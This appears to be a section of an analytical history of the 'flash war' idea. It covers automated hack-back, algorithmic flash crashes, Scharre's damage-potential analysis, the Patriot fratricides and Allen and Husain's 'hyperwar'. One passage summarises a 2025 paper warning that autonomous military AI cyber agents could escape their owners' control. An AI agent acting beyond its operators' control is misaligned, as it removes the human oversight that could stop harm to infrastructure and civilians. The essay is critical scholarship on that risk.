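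The necessity argument is weaker for weapons than for network defense. A network defender mostly changes its own property, and if a patch breaks a program, an administrator can restore the old version, as the Grand Challenge machines could. Nobody can undo a missile strike on an airliner. Automatic retaliation against another country's power grid would be more like the missile strike than the patch. Lynn had warned that computer-induced failures of power or transport could cause massive physical damage.

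Physical weapons also have limits that software lacks. A program can send the same attack a million times for almost nothing, whereas an air-defense battery may have only a few dozen missiles before it must reload. A drone crossing a border at 200 kilometers an hour needs half an hour to reach a target 100 kilometers inside it, which gives someone time to make a phone call. Although these limits do not make a first mistake less deadly, they make a long chain of mistakes within seconds harder to imagine, unless the weapons are already close together and loaded.

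In the Grand Challenge, seven machines attacked and adapted to one another for hours, but the attacks did not escalate. By fuzyll's figures, the number of programs with a successful attack against them peaked at seven out of 15 in one round and later fell to zero. The contest was a limited test of feedback, however, because the organizers kept changing the programs and the rules gave the machines no way to escalate, whether by attacking an opponent's power supply or by treating a patch as a hostile act.

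### The evidence by 2026

By late 2026 nobody had publicly documented automated defenders escalating against each other. Secrecy could explain some of this, since a government whose software had attacked a foreign hospital by mistake would have good reason to keep quiet. A simpler explanation is that most active defenses only block traffic. If two such systems face each other, each blocks the other and the exchange ends. Escalation requires systems on both sides that are permitted to strike back. MonsterMind, the best-known program said to have had that ability, remains unconfirmed.

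People carried out American cyberattacks manually for longer than the talk of network speed implied. The Center for Public Integrity described the decade before IKE, a later military system, as a period of "manual combat". IKE can run strings of programs automatically and predicts whether a mission will succeed, but it supports a room of some 200 people working at keyboards.

More capable software could change this. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that states will inevitably build AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations on their own, and could lose control of them. Its proposals include non-digital backups for critical infrastructure and research on how to disable a rogue agent. The danger it describes, a single agent that its owner cannot stop, could arise without an automated opponent.

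## How "flash war" entered the autonomous weapons debate, 2015 and 2016

Writers on autonomous weapons usually trace the term "flash war" to Scharre's February 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, but the term is at least ten months older. Alexander Velez-Green, then an intern at Scharre's think tank, CNAS, used it in April 2015 in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, published in Defense One. The second round of the Geneva talks was held that week, and Velez-Green wanted the delegates to consider how such weapons could start a war that nobody had ordered.

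No earlier use of the term is known, but the fear is much older. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and arms-control campaigner, traced his own concern to 1988, the year the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. He was then an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, where one of his first proposals was a ban on letting machines decide to kill. In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 guest post for IEEE Spectrum, he recalled expecting that once fighting had started, the speed and complexity of automated combat would put the machines effectively beyond human control. In *Stopping killer robots* (2014), he also warned of a robotic arms race that would threaten global peace.

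John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, brought the study of industrial accidents into the debate. The program for UNIDIR's October 2014 event, *Weapons, technology and human control*, lists a talk by him on catastrophic accidents in complex systems. Scharre later cited the talk and thanked Borrie for comments on his report.

Security writers had also noticed the stock market's flash crash of May 2010, but they saw it as a possible weapon. Six months after the crash, Jones (2010) wrote in *Flash Crash Revealed A Market Vulnerable To Cyberterrorists* that the ability to crash a market would be an incredible tool for cyberwarfare. Velez-Green instead used the crash as a model of how competing machines could produce a result that none of their owners wanted.

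### The $23 million textbook

Velez-Green began with an example from Amazon. On April 18, 2011, the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on insect genetics, passed $23.6 million there. Two booksellers had left their pricing to software. One seller's program always set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the second seller's program always set its price at 1.27059 times the first's.

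Each rule could make sense by itself. One seller wants to be slightly cheaper, and the other may have better reviews and expect customers to pay extra. But each round, in which both programs take a turn, raises the price by about 26.8 percent (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268). If the book started at $20, it would cost about $216 after 10 rounds, $2,300 after 20 and $25,000 after 30, and it would pass $23 million in the 59th round.

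Prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is more than 1, and fall if it is less. The same condition would apply to two countries that retaliate automatically. Suppose one country's system answers every attack with 90 percent of the force it has just received, and the other's answers with 120 percent. Since 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08, the exchange grows by 8 percent a round, even though the first country always responds with less force than it received. If the second country's figure were 105 percent, the exchange would shrink. A programmer who knows only one of the two rules cannot tell whether the exchange will grow or shrink.

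The textbook is a poor example of machine speed, though. Its price kept rising because nobody was checking it. If the programs updated their prices once a day, 59 rounds would take about two months, and either seller could have stepped in at any point.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

Speed mattered much more in the flash crash. American share and futures indices fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost almost 1,000 points. In Velez-Green's account, the crash began when a mutual fund used a program to sell a large number of e-minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program had instructions to sell as fast as possible, and it took 20 minutes to complete a sale that normally took five hours.

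High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts. These firms run programs that buy and sell within milliseconds to profit from small price changes, and they do not want to own anything for long. Their programs therefore put the contracts back on sale almost at once, while the fund's program was still offering more. Sellers now outnumbered buyers, and the price of e-minis plunged. This frightened other traders, who stopped buying and selling. With so few buyers left, share prices briefly collapsed too.

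This could happen without any of the programs malfunctioning. The fund's program was selling quickly and the trading firms' programs were reselling quickly, as their owners intended. Velez-Green wrote that the programs had interacted so fast that they effectively "decided" their own course.

After the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission updated its circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading across the market when prices fall too far too fast. Velez-Green thought a person in the loop could serve as a "human circuit breaker" for weapons.

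### Two countries hacking back

He then described how a flash war might begin between two countries whose active cyber defenses can strike back. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. Country B's defenses trace the intrusion and attack the computers it came from, without human approval. Country A's defenses treat this as a new attack and respond in the same way.

Velez-Green suggested two ways this initial exchange of attacks could grow. The number of attacks might cross a preset limit, which would authorize a system to retaliate against networks it had previously left alone. Or the fight might spread by itself, as attacks knock out some networks and others come online to continue the retaliation. He conceded that hacking back was neither current nor expected American policy and that it would be extremely hard, though technically feasible.

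People might notice the escalation and still not stop it. If Country B stops hacking back, it leaves itself open to Country A, which has the same worry about Country B. Velez-Green called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

Whether the situation is a true prisoner's dilemma depends on what the two governments want. Suppose each side loses nothing if both stop, 10 if both carry on, and 20 if it stops alone. If Country A would gain 5 by attacking after Country B has stopped, its best choice is always to carry on, which makes this a true prisoner's dilemma. But if Country A would lose 2 by attacking then, perhaps because the damage also hurts its own trade, it would rather stop as soon as it trusts Country B to do so. This second case seems more likely in a war that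 neither side chose, and a telephone call or a one-hour pause might then be enough to end the exchange. Velez-Green's own example lies somewhere between the two cases, since Country A started the exchange by stealing information and may well want to steal more.

Country B could also stop its counterattacks and simply go on blocking Country A's.

Velez-Green thought autonomous weapons had "great potential to promote strategic stability" and did not want them banned. He asked armed forces to consider what they would gain or lose by keeping a person in the loop, how each weapon could malfunction, and what other autonomous weapons it might meet.

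### Damage potential

Scharre's February 2016 report is mostly about a different problem, a single autonomous weapon that goes wrong. He set aside the legal and moral questions, assumed that the weapon would usually work, and asked how much damage a failure could do before a person could correct it. He called this the weapon's damage potential.

Damage potential depends on how hazardous the job is, which is low for a toaster and high for a bomber, and on how long it takes to correct a failure. For weapons, Scharre added the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can reach. Suppose an air-defense battery starts firing at friendly aircraft once every ten seconds, and its supervisor needs a minute to understand the problem and switch it off. The battery can fire six missiles in that time, or four if it carries only four. If an operator has to approve each shot, it may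 fire one missile before anyone sees the mistake.

Scharre compared four weapons that attack radars, including two hypothetical drones. He supposed that all four used the same sensor and software, and that the software had started to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | Time in the air | Possible wrong targets before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
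| HARM, a homing missile | The crew that launches it | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a single-use weapon that circles and searches | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy already launched |
| Drone that asks permission | A remote operator | Hours | One |
| Drone that does not ask | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The total also depends on how many copies are in use, because identical weapons have identical flaws. Twenty of the four-missile batteries could fire 80 missiles at friendly aircraft if the same conditions caused the same error in all of them. Human errors vary more. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake.

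This is the most convincing part of the report because it doesn't depend on machines making more mistakes than people. A machine that fails less often than a person can still do more harm in total if nobody can stop it.

### Normal accidents

Scharre then argued that some failures are inevitable, drawing on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow used "normal accident" for a failure that is bound to occur eventually in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can react.

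The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on March 28, 1979. In Scharre's summary of Perrow, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and made it shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked the water, and a repair tag hid the warning light. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. Within 13 seconds of the first fault, the automatic safety systems and the operators had all reacted without dealing with either valve. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

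Each fault was small and preventable. The operators struggled because the faults combined in ways that the control room, with some 2,000 alarms, did not show.

In *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie (2014) had already applied the theory to nuclear weapons. He argued that the systems controlling them must be complex and tightly coupled for deterrence to work, so the risk is inherent in the policy. A government that wants to be able to launch before enemy missiles land cannot also build in hours of delay. The same would apply to an armed force that bought autonomous weapons for their speed, since adding time for checks would take away that speed.

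According to the theory, an accident will happen eventually, but that could mean once in a war or once in a thousand years, and the difference matters a great deal. Good organization can also make accidents much less frequent. Scharre gave the example of the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety program called SUBSAFE and has never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre doubted that armed forces in many countries could do the same for all their autonomous weapons. He is probably right, but the example still shows that "inevitable" accidents can become very rare.

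### The Patriot shootdowns

The report's main military evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in ten days.

On March 24 a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. A separate system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves, which had performed badly in many training exercises, should have caught the error but did not. The battery needed a person's approval to fire. The operator accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot, and the missile killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation later criticized Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

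After that the Army kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On April 2 a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, possibly from other radars nearby. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready so that it could respond. But the battery was also set to fire automatically, so switching it to ready made it fire. The operator either did not know this would happen or had forgotten. The battery's missile flew toward the false target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Army investigators never established why it hit that aircraft.

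A third case nearly followed, and it looks more like the start of a flash war than the first two. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery, destroying its radar but killing nobody. A machine's mistake had led two parts of the same armed force to treat each other as enemies, and the incident went no further because people on both sides could find out what had happened.

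Scharre used the Patriot to explain why a small failure rate can mislead. The batteries fired in 11 engagements, so the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of them, which Army investigators called unacceptable. But there were 60 batteries in the field, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target. A weapon that attacks friendly forces in 1 of every 10,000 encounters would make 100 such attacks in 1 million encounters and 500 in 5 million, but a commander who hears only the rate may think the weapon fairly safe.

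If the real Patriot had 2 million encounters, its two shootdowns amount to one in a million, a rate 100 times lower than this hypothetical weapon's. Scharre's total also assumes that everyone keeps using the weapon after the first few disasters. People quickly regained control in 2003, but he thought a fully autonomous version might give them no chance to stop it.

Even the smaller number of encounters in peacetime would be dangerous. If rival countries' armed drones met 20 times a day and 1 meeting in 10,000 went wrong, there would be a shooting about every 500 days. Nobody knows the true rate for weapons that do not yet exist. Scharre cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that before the *Challenger* accident, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with engineers giving the more pessimistic figures.

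### Petrov and the human circuit breaker

Velez-Green and Scharre both used the story of Stanislav Petrov to show what a person can add. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He had orders to pass such an alert to his superiors. Tensions were high at the time. AI and Faith's review of Scharre's later book, *Army of None*, notes that the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

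Petrov distrusted the new system and thought that a real American attack would involve many more than five missiles. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Scharre asked what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place and answered, "Whatever it was programmed to do."

Petrov's story is good evidence for keeping people in decisions about nuclear war, but weaker evidence that a flash war could happen. No American system reacted to the Soviet one, and Petrov had minutes to think, which a person would not have in a fight between very fast machines. His decision prevented a nuclear war only if his superiors would otherwise have believed the alert and launched, and Scharre admitted that nobody can know whether they would have.

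People are not always as skeptical as Petrov. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado could also have doubted the machine, but did not. Scharre argued that a human circuit breaker is useful even when it fails the first time, because a person who approves shots one by one separates each from the next. This makes the system less tightly coupled and keeps a single error from turning into dozens.

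A person can sometimes call off an attack within seconds. On April 17, 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, two American F-15E crews tried to hit a mobile radar in Serbia with a bomb that an officer steered using the picture from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording showed a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

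Scharre concluded that people and machines should work together, and compared this with "centaur" chess, in which a human player consults a computer. But he acknowledged in a footnote that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds a move, the human adds nothing to the computer and may make its play worse. He expected this time threshold to rise as computers improved. The threshold is a serious problem for the human circuit breaker, since armed forces are most likely to remove people when people have the least time.

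### How far the market analogy holds

The term appears in the conclusion of Scharre's report. He wrote that competition pushes armed forces to act faster, which requires more automation, which speeds up the fighting again. Unexpected interactions between autonomous systems, or hacking, could then lead to a "flash war". He relied mainly on the comparison with the stock market to argue that one faulty weapon could lead to a war between governments.

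The comparison between trading and war is good in some ways. Traders and armed forces both hide their methods from competitors, so nobody can test all their programs together beforehand. Both have reason to act first, and an opponent who works out how their programs react can exploit them.

Scharre thought war would be worse in one respect, because regulators can stop a market but in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Markets have remained turbulent even with circuit breakers, which halt trading in individual stocks a few times on an average day and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Fortune (2017) listed further flash crashes in US Treasury bonds, the dollar, shares and silver between 2014 and 2017. But the breakers stop everybody at once, so no trader loses by being the first to stop. Governments can halt their own forces and telephone each other, but no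 outside authority can make both sides stop at the same moment.

The causes of the 2010 crash are still in dispute, and each explanation has a different lesson for war. The SEC's first report attributed the crash to one large automated sale and its interaction with other programs, the explanation that best fits a flash war. A few days after Velez-Green's article, US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator held him at least partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. If manipulation was the main cause, armed forces should worry more about enemies who deliberately trick their machines. The article in Fortune traced the crash to a single investor who had removed the price and time limits from a selling program, which would make it a case of careless programming. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which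 also warns of flash wars, argues that human intervention made the crash worse because investors sold in response. If so, putting people in the loop might not help.

Scharre reported most of this dispute himself. He wrote that independent researchers pointed to several causes acting together, and the analyses agreed at least that automated trading had made the crash worse. This shows that fast programs can worsen a crisis, but not that they can cause one on their own.

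Weapons also differ from trades. Flight times and ammunition limit weapons, but not trades or cyberattacks. Even Scharre's worst case, a weapon that attacks friendly forces until it runs out of ammunition, would therefore end by itself. The traders were all reacting to the same falling price, whereas most weapons react only to what their own sensors detect nearby. This second difference could shrink if armed forces network their weapons to share one picture of the battle.

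Withdrawal also has opposite effects in markets and in combat. In 2010 prices fell further because frightened traders left the market and few buyers remained. If frightened commanders switch off their weapons, there is less shooting. A country that does so alone may suffer for it, but its withdrawal does not intensify the fighting. On the other hand, share prices can recover after a crash, while even a short flash war could kill thousands of people or leave two governments fighting a real war at human speed.

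### Scharre's caution and Gubrud's answer

Scharre was more careful than many who later borrowed the term. He wrote that the drawbacks and benefits of autonomous weapons were still speculative, and that people also make mistakes and commit atrocities in war. He saw clear value in defensive weapons that fire under human supervision, because an attack with many missiles could overwhelm a crew. He accepted that a weaker country, or one whose survival is at stake, might reasonably take larger risks with automation. He thought autonomous weapons were almost certainly less dangerous than nuclear weapons, but worried that armed forces would take less care with them for that reason. He recommended more openness between states and common "rules of the road", and did not call for a ban.

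Gubrud thought this was too weak. In his guest post for IEEE Spectrum, he agreed that networks of autonomous weapons "could accidentally ignite a war" and then escalate it out of control. But he doubted that people could act as fail-safes, since it is "asking a lot of humans to remain calm" when their machines report an attack. By the time someone had identified a false alarm, the weapons might already be fighting. He also argued that governments unable to agree on a simple ban would hardly manage to negotiate complicated rules.

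His first objection is strong, and the Tornado case supports it. His second is doubtful, since governments may accept a modest rule because it lets them keep their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis without first agreeing to give up their missiles. A ban would also need a way to verify that drones able to request human approval before attacking always do so. Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann had proposed cryptographic records to prove that a person had approved each attack. Such records might settle that question after an incident, but they would not slow the incident itself.

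Scharre and Gubrud had nearly the same fear but favored opposite policies. Scharre had helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which allows such weapons under certain conditions. Gubrud had wanted to outlaw them since 1988 and regarded the directive as permission for an arms race.

### From the report to *Army of None*

At first, only a small group discussed accidental war. In April 2016 UNIDIR held an expert meeting that included Scharre and Borrie. That month Borrie (2016), in *Understanding Different Types of Risks*, asked whether anyone had systematically mapped how autonomous weapons might behave in ways their designers and operators did not intend. In late 2017, Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, still wrote that the weapons' effect on peace and stability had received comparatively little systematic attention.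 Later academic work would start to fill this gap.

The UN talks did less to spread the term than one might expect. When Scharre addressed the government experts in Geneva on November 15, 2017, he did not mention flash war, speed or escalation. He asked which decisions in war people should still make even if they had all the technology they could imagine (*Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, 2017). He pointed out that the program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself the game of Go in three days and then beaten an earlier champion program by 100 games to none, so any rule tied to current technology would soon be out of date.

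Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) gave the term a much wider audience. It opens with Petrov, and its fourth part is titled "Flash War". Scharre also returned to the hack-back loop, writing that automated retaliation could cause a "flash cyberwar", though he added that there were no publicly known examples of such retaliation. He explained that the Pentagon's 2012 directive does not cover cyberweapons because its drafters, although they thought them important, feared that including them would make the policy too complicated to pass.

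Scharre's interviews for the book suggest that defense officials were also considering the idea. Robert Work, who publicly promoted machines that help people, told him that the Pentagon would let machines make some targeting decisions in defensive cases where everyone approaching is hostile. He gave "a cyber counter attack" as an example and acknowledged that this approach carried risks. Bradford Tousley, a DARPA official, wanted autonomy in cyberspace only for defense. Work's condition that everyone approaching be hostile is hard to meet on the internet because, as Lynn had warned, attacks often come from hijacked servers in neutral countries.

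By September 2018 Scharre had reduced the argument to a few lines for a general audience. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have, so a flash war would be "downright disastrous". Such a short version leaves little room for the dispute over what caused the 2010 crash, which takes up a page of his 2016 report. In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, he again began with stock trading, but he presented flash war as a question, asking whether machines could interact so fast that people would struggle to control the escalation.

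## "On Hyperwar" by John Allen and Amir Husain, 2017

John Allen and Amir Husain expected much the same speed that worried Scharre, but they wanted the United States to prepare to use it. In July 2017, the year before *Army of None* appeared, they published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. They redefined hyperwar as fighting in which people make hardly any of the decisions in the OODA loop, so response times shrink to almost nothing. People would set broad goals, and machines would then plan the fighting, carry it out and adapt as it went on, making thousands of decisions without further human input.

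Allen and Husain traced the word "hyperwar" to World War II. They said it had then referred to fighting in many theaters at once, but they gave no example. They did not mention its 1990s meaning, a very fast air campaign.

Allen, a retired Marine general, had led the NATO force in Afghanistan for almost 19 months from July 2011, when it had 150,000 troops. He later served as the president's envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State. Husain was the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas. In an August 2017 interview with C4ISRNET (*Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict*), he compared the company's software for predicting machine failures to building R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. He had worked for years on attack and defense software for computer networks before he met Allen. By August 2018 Allen sat on SparkCognition's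 board, so both men had ties to a company that stood to gain if armed forces took their advice.

### Two destroyers

The article opens with an imagined attack on an American destroyer on January 2, 2018, six months after publication. Hackers blind the ship's sensors and lock the crew out of its defenses before anyone notices. A swarm of autonomous weapons then strikes in waves, with some weapons setting up attacks for others. The attack is over in minutes, and the captain orders his crew to abandon ship.

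No armed force is known to have had such a swarm in 2018. In January of that year, 13 drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, but the Russians defeated them with antiaircraft guns and electronic warfare. Allen and Husain later judged it unlikely that a single swarming program had controlled the drones.

In a second vignette, dated May 28, 2027, the destroyer USS *Infinity* survives a similar attack because it has AI. Several steps in the story needed technology that did not exist when the article appeared.

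| What happens aboard the *Infinity* | Could a ship do this in 2017? |
|---|---|
| AI detects a cyberattack and defeats it within microseconds | No. The Cyber Grand Challenge machines needed seconds at best, on a simplified operating system |
| In under a second, AI infers that a physical attack will follow, and it warns the fleet | Data links could carry the warning, but no software could reliably make the inference |
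| Within ten seconds the ship has sounded the alarm by itself and the captain is wearing an augmented-reality headset | Headsets existed, but captains did not command warships through them |
| The captain sees that his weapons are tracking the swarm and launches "antiswarm batteries" with a sweep of his hand | Radars could track many objects, but the batteries did not exist |
| Autonomous aircraft ignore decoys and collide with the attackers or explode beside them | No. Armed forces had flown test swarms, but not swarms that could fight each other |
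| The weapons officer releases the close-in guns | Yes. The Phalanx was decades old |
| Three blasts kill and wound sailors, and AI reroutes power around the damage | Partly. Some ships had automated firefighting and power controls |
| The captain checks each sailor's pulse and breathing on a display | The body sensors existed, but not a shipboard system like this |

People make the important decisions in this story. The captain launches the aircraft and the weapons officer releases the guns, much as a crew switches an air-defense battery to automatic. The captain later reflects that the ship was at risk nearly every time a person had to act, but the story never shows which human decision came too late.

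The *Infinity* does need a fast defense. An attacker flying at twice the speed of sound covers 20 kilometers in about half a minute, and the captain takes up to ten seconds of that to put on his headset. But ships had used automatic guns for this reason since long before 2017. Allen and Husain wanted to show that machines should also plan and run whole campaigns, and a story about a ship's last line of defense cannot show that. They never identify the attacker or say what the war is about, so there is nobody to negotiate with in the story.

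### The argument for going first

The rest of the U.S. Naval Institute article makes an argument that Allen and Husain extended over the next few years. It begins with the limits of human decision-makers, who are slow, get tired and take years to train. Software can run on cheap hardware and be copied to every available machine. If one AI pilot becomes expert at destroying air defenses, every aircraft can have its skills at once, and an aircraft can change specialty by loading a different program. Allen and Husain called this an effectively infinite supply of decision-making.

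Allen and Husain's evidence on human tiredness is thin. They credited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with showing that a lack of glucose makes judges decide appeals wrongly. They seem to be referring to a 2011 study of Israeli parole judges, which Kahneman described but did not conduct. The study found that the judges granted fewer requests the longer they had gone without a break, but it did not measure their glucose or establish that any ruling was wrong.

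Allen and Husain also described "concurrency of action", in which a machine coordinates many sensors and weapons at the same moment. A small force could then gather at one point, win there, scatter and gather again somewhere else before the enemy could send help. Lanchester's square law, a textbook model of aimed fire, illustrates the advantage. In this model, a force's strength is the square of its numbers. If 32 drones fight 100 equally good defenders all at once, the drones have a strength of 1,024 against 10,000 and lose badly. If the defenders are in ten separate groups of ten, each group has a strength of only 100. The drones can defeat all ten groups one after another, because the groups' strengths add up to just 1,000.

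This works only while the groups cannot help one another, as Allen and Husain stated. If the defenders also have machines to coordinate them, they can gather just as quickly and the advantage disappears.

In August 2018 the U.S. Naval Institute published a sequel in which Allen and Husain applied the idea to the balance of power. Generals had long estimated a country's military potential partly by counting the people fit to serve. If machines could analyze intelligence, support decisions and do some of the fighting, that count would matter less and money would matter more. They expected small, rich states to gain the most, and said Qatar and the United Arab Emirates already had outsized influence. Large states could put autonomous controls into old equipment, as China had been doing for years with fighter jets designed in the 1950s. Insurgents could do something similar with shop-bought drones.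 Taiwan's defense ministry, which has to plan against a far more populous rival, published a Chinese translation of the article, *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (2019).

The last step in the argument is that the United States must adopt these weapons because its rivals will. Much of the argument depends on this premise, but the 2017 article supports it with little more than a statement that near-peer opponents were "investing heavily" and already had some AI-powered weapons, such as cruise missiles. A country can spend a lot on military AI and still keep officers in charge of it. In Miklaucic's *Interview with General John R. Allen, USMC (ret.)* (2018), Allen said that the Chinese government alone was putting $150 billion into research on AI and emerging technology. He was probably misreading China's 2017 AI plan, which set a target of one trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, for the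 yearly output of the country's core AI industry by 2030, not for government research spending. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the more careful claim that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" on automation.

Two other premises matter as much. The first is that slow decisions, rather than shortages of missiles, fuel or good information, hold armed forces back. The second is that machines will make good enough decisions for the extra speed to be useful.

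Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Husain told C4ISRNET that the United States had a natural edge in training because it could afford so much of it, and that copyable AI pilots would shrink this edge. If so, the United States has more to lose from hyperwar than most countries, and might do better to slow its spread. In his 2021 *PRISM* article, *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain dismissed a ban on fully autonomous systems, partly because he saw AI as a science like physics, not an object that inspectors can find. But chemistry is also a science, and most governments have agreed to ban chemical weapons. His own example of old jets turned into drones supports his case better, because an inspector could not easily tell whether a person or a program chose the aircraft's targets.

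### NATO, the book and the Pentagon talk

Allen took the idea to Europe within months. With a former NATO commander, a former head of the Royal Navy and the analyst Julian Lindley-French, he wrote a paper for GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, on how the alliance should prepare for hyperwar. According to Lindley-French's summary in *Future War NATO* (2017), the paper tells the story of a 2025 naval battle with Russia twice. NATO loses in the first version because it failed to invest in AI, quantum computing and drone swarms, and wins in the second because it did. The *Proceedings* article had used the same device with its two destroyers. Such stories can make a danger vivid, but they are not evidence, because the writers decide what the technology can do and who wins.

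MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported in 2018 that Allen had led the committee behind a NATO report on hyperwar, and that panelists at a defense conference in San Diego agreed the United States had to keep up with other countries, especially in AI. A 2019 piece from the U.S. Naval Institute credited Allen and Husain with the term and imagined a future secretary of defense during a war in Asia. Machines have apparently sped up the fighting in that story, but the secretary complains that the president's "chronic indecision" has led to thousands of deaths.

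Allen and Husain also produced a book of essays by several contributors, *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century*. SparkCognition's press published the book, which is unrelated to the unsigned 1990s study of the same name. An extract that the two men placed in an Indian defense magazine repeats the 2017 article almost word for word.

By 2021 Husain was writing that most of the book's scenarios had already come to pass. One of his examples was the September 2019 drone and missile attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq, because the book had described autonomous drones attacking oil installations. The book's scenario was a fair warning about cheap long-range weapons, but an oil plant does not move, so a weapon can reach it by following coordinates that a person entered beforehand. His other example was China's conversion of old jets into drones. The August 2018 article had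 described China as already doing this, so it hardly counts as a prediction.

Husain's list of recent military developments has a similar problem. It includes 80 Russian drones flying at once over Syria and the Turkish TB2 drones that helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces in 2020. Most of these aircraft had remote pilots, and Husain himself suggested that pilots in Turkey, hundreds of miles away, had flown the TB2s. The list is good evidence that unmanned weapons were spreading, but it provides little evidence about whether human decisions were disappearing.

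His argument about cost is stronger. By his figures, an American attack helicopter cost $100 million to $125 million, carried 8 to 16 antitank missiles and could fly for about two and a half hours. A TB2 cost about $2 million, carried two missiles and could fly for 24 hours. For $100 million, a country could buy 50 drones carrying a total of 100 missiles. That is a strong reason to buy drones even if people fly all of them.

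On December 16, 2021, the Pentagon's Strategic Multilayer Assessment program hosted a talk by Allen and Husain. Allen was by then president of the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank. According to the official summary, Allen and Husain's *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen warned that if the United States fell behind, it would decide and adapt more slowly, hit targets less accurately and be easier to surprise. He wanted it to adopt new technology early and move through the OODA loop so fast that opponents would have to close their own loop to zero, leading to their "moral collapse". The summary may have garbled this, since in the 2017 article the winning side is the one with a loop of nearly zero. Allen probably meant that opponents would have no time left to think, and "moral" probably refers to their will to fight. Such pressure is dangerous, though, because an opponent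 might hand its decisions to machines before they were ready. The United States would then have helped create the kind of enemy that Scharre worried about.

### Speed and explanation

In the 2017 interview, Husain described a balance between speed and human control. With too little human control too soon, he said, "we risk compromising transparency and safety", but with too much, a faster enemy wins. He listed explainability, meaning AI that can show people the reasons for its decisions, among the things the government should fund. He expected a person to keep pulling the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in small conflicts and in peacetime, and he said that the choice to start a war rests with humans. He also held that anyone who fielded machines that broke the laws of war should face prosecution. In the interview with Miklaucic, Allen said that the human role should be the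 subject of "an enormous ethical debate".

These positions are hard to reconcile with the definition of hyperwar. If a system makes 1,000 decisions in a few seconds and a person needs one minute to read the reasons for each, reading them all takes almost 17 hours. Explanations can help engineers test the system before a battle and help investigators afterward, but they cannot help a commander who has to approve or stop the decisions as they happen. An armed force that wants real human approval has to make those decisions more slowly.

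Husain also made a serious humanitarian argument. A soldier may shoot early out of fear, whereas a commander can order a machine to wait, go closer and make sure of its target, because losing the machine matters less. He imagined a swarm that confirms the identity of one terrorist leader and kills only that person. But waiting gives up some of the machine's speed, so this argument supports expendable machines more than fast ones. In 2018 Allen and Husain worried that leaders would find wars easier to justify if only machines were at risk, and that the reprisals might then escalate. They nevertheless concluded that a tighter OODA loop was too useful to ignore.

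### Objections and replies

Critics of any theory of fast war can point to friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents and delays that make simple things difficult in war. C4ISRNET asked Husain whether hyperwar would make Clausewitz's comparison of war to gambling obsolete. He said no. War would still be about probabilities, but better intelligence and precision would help a commander shift them. This answer is reasonable and far more modest than the article's promise of "perfect coordination".

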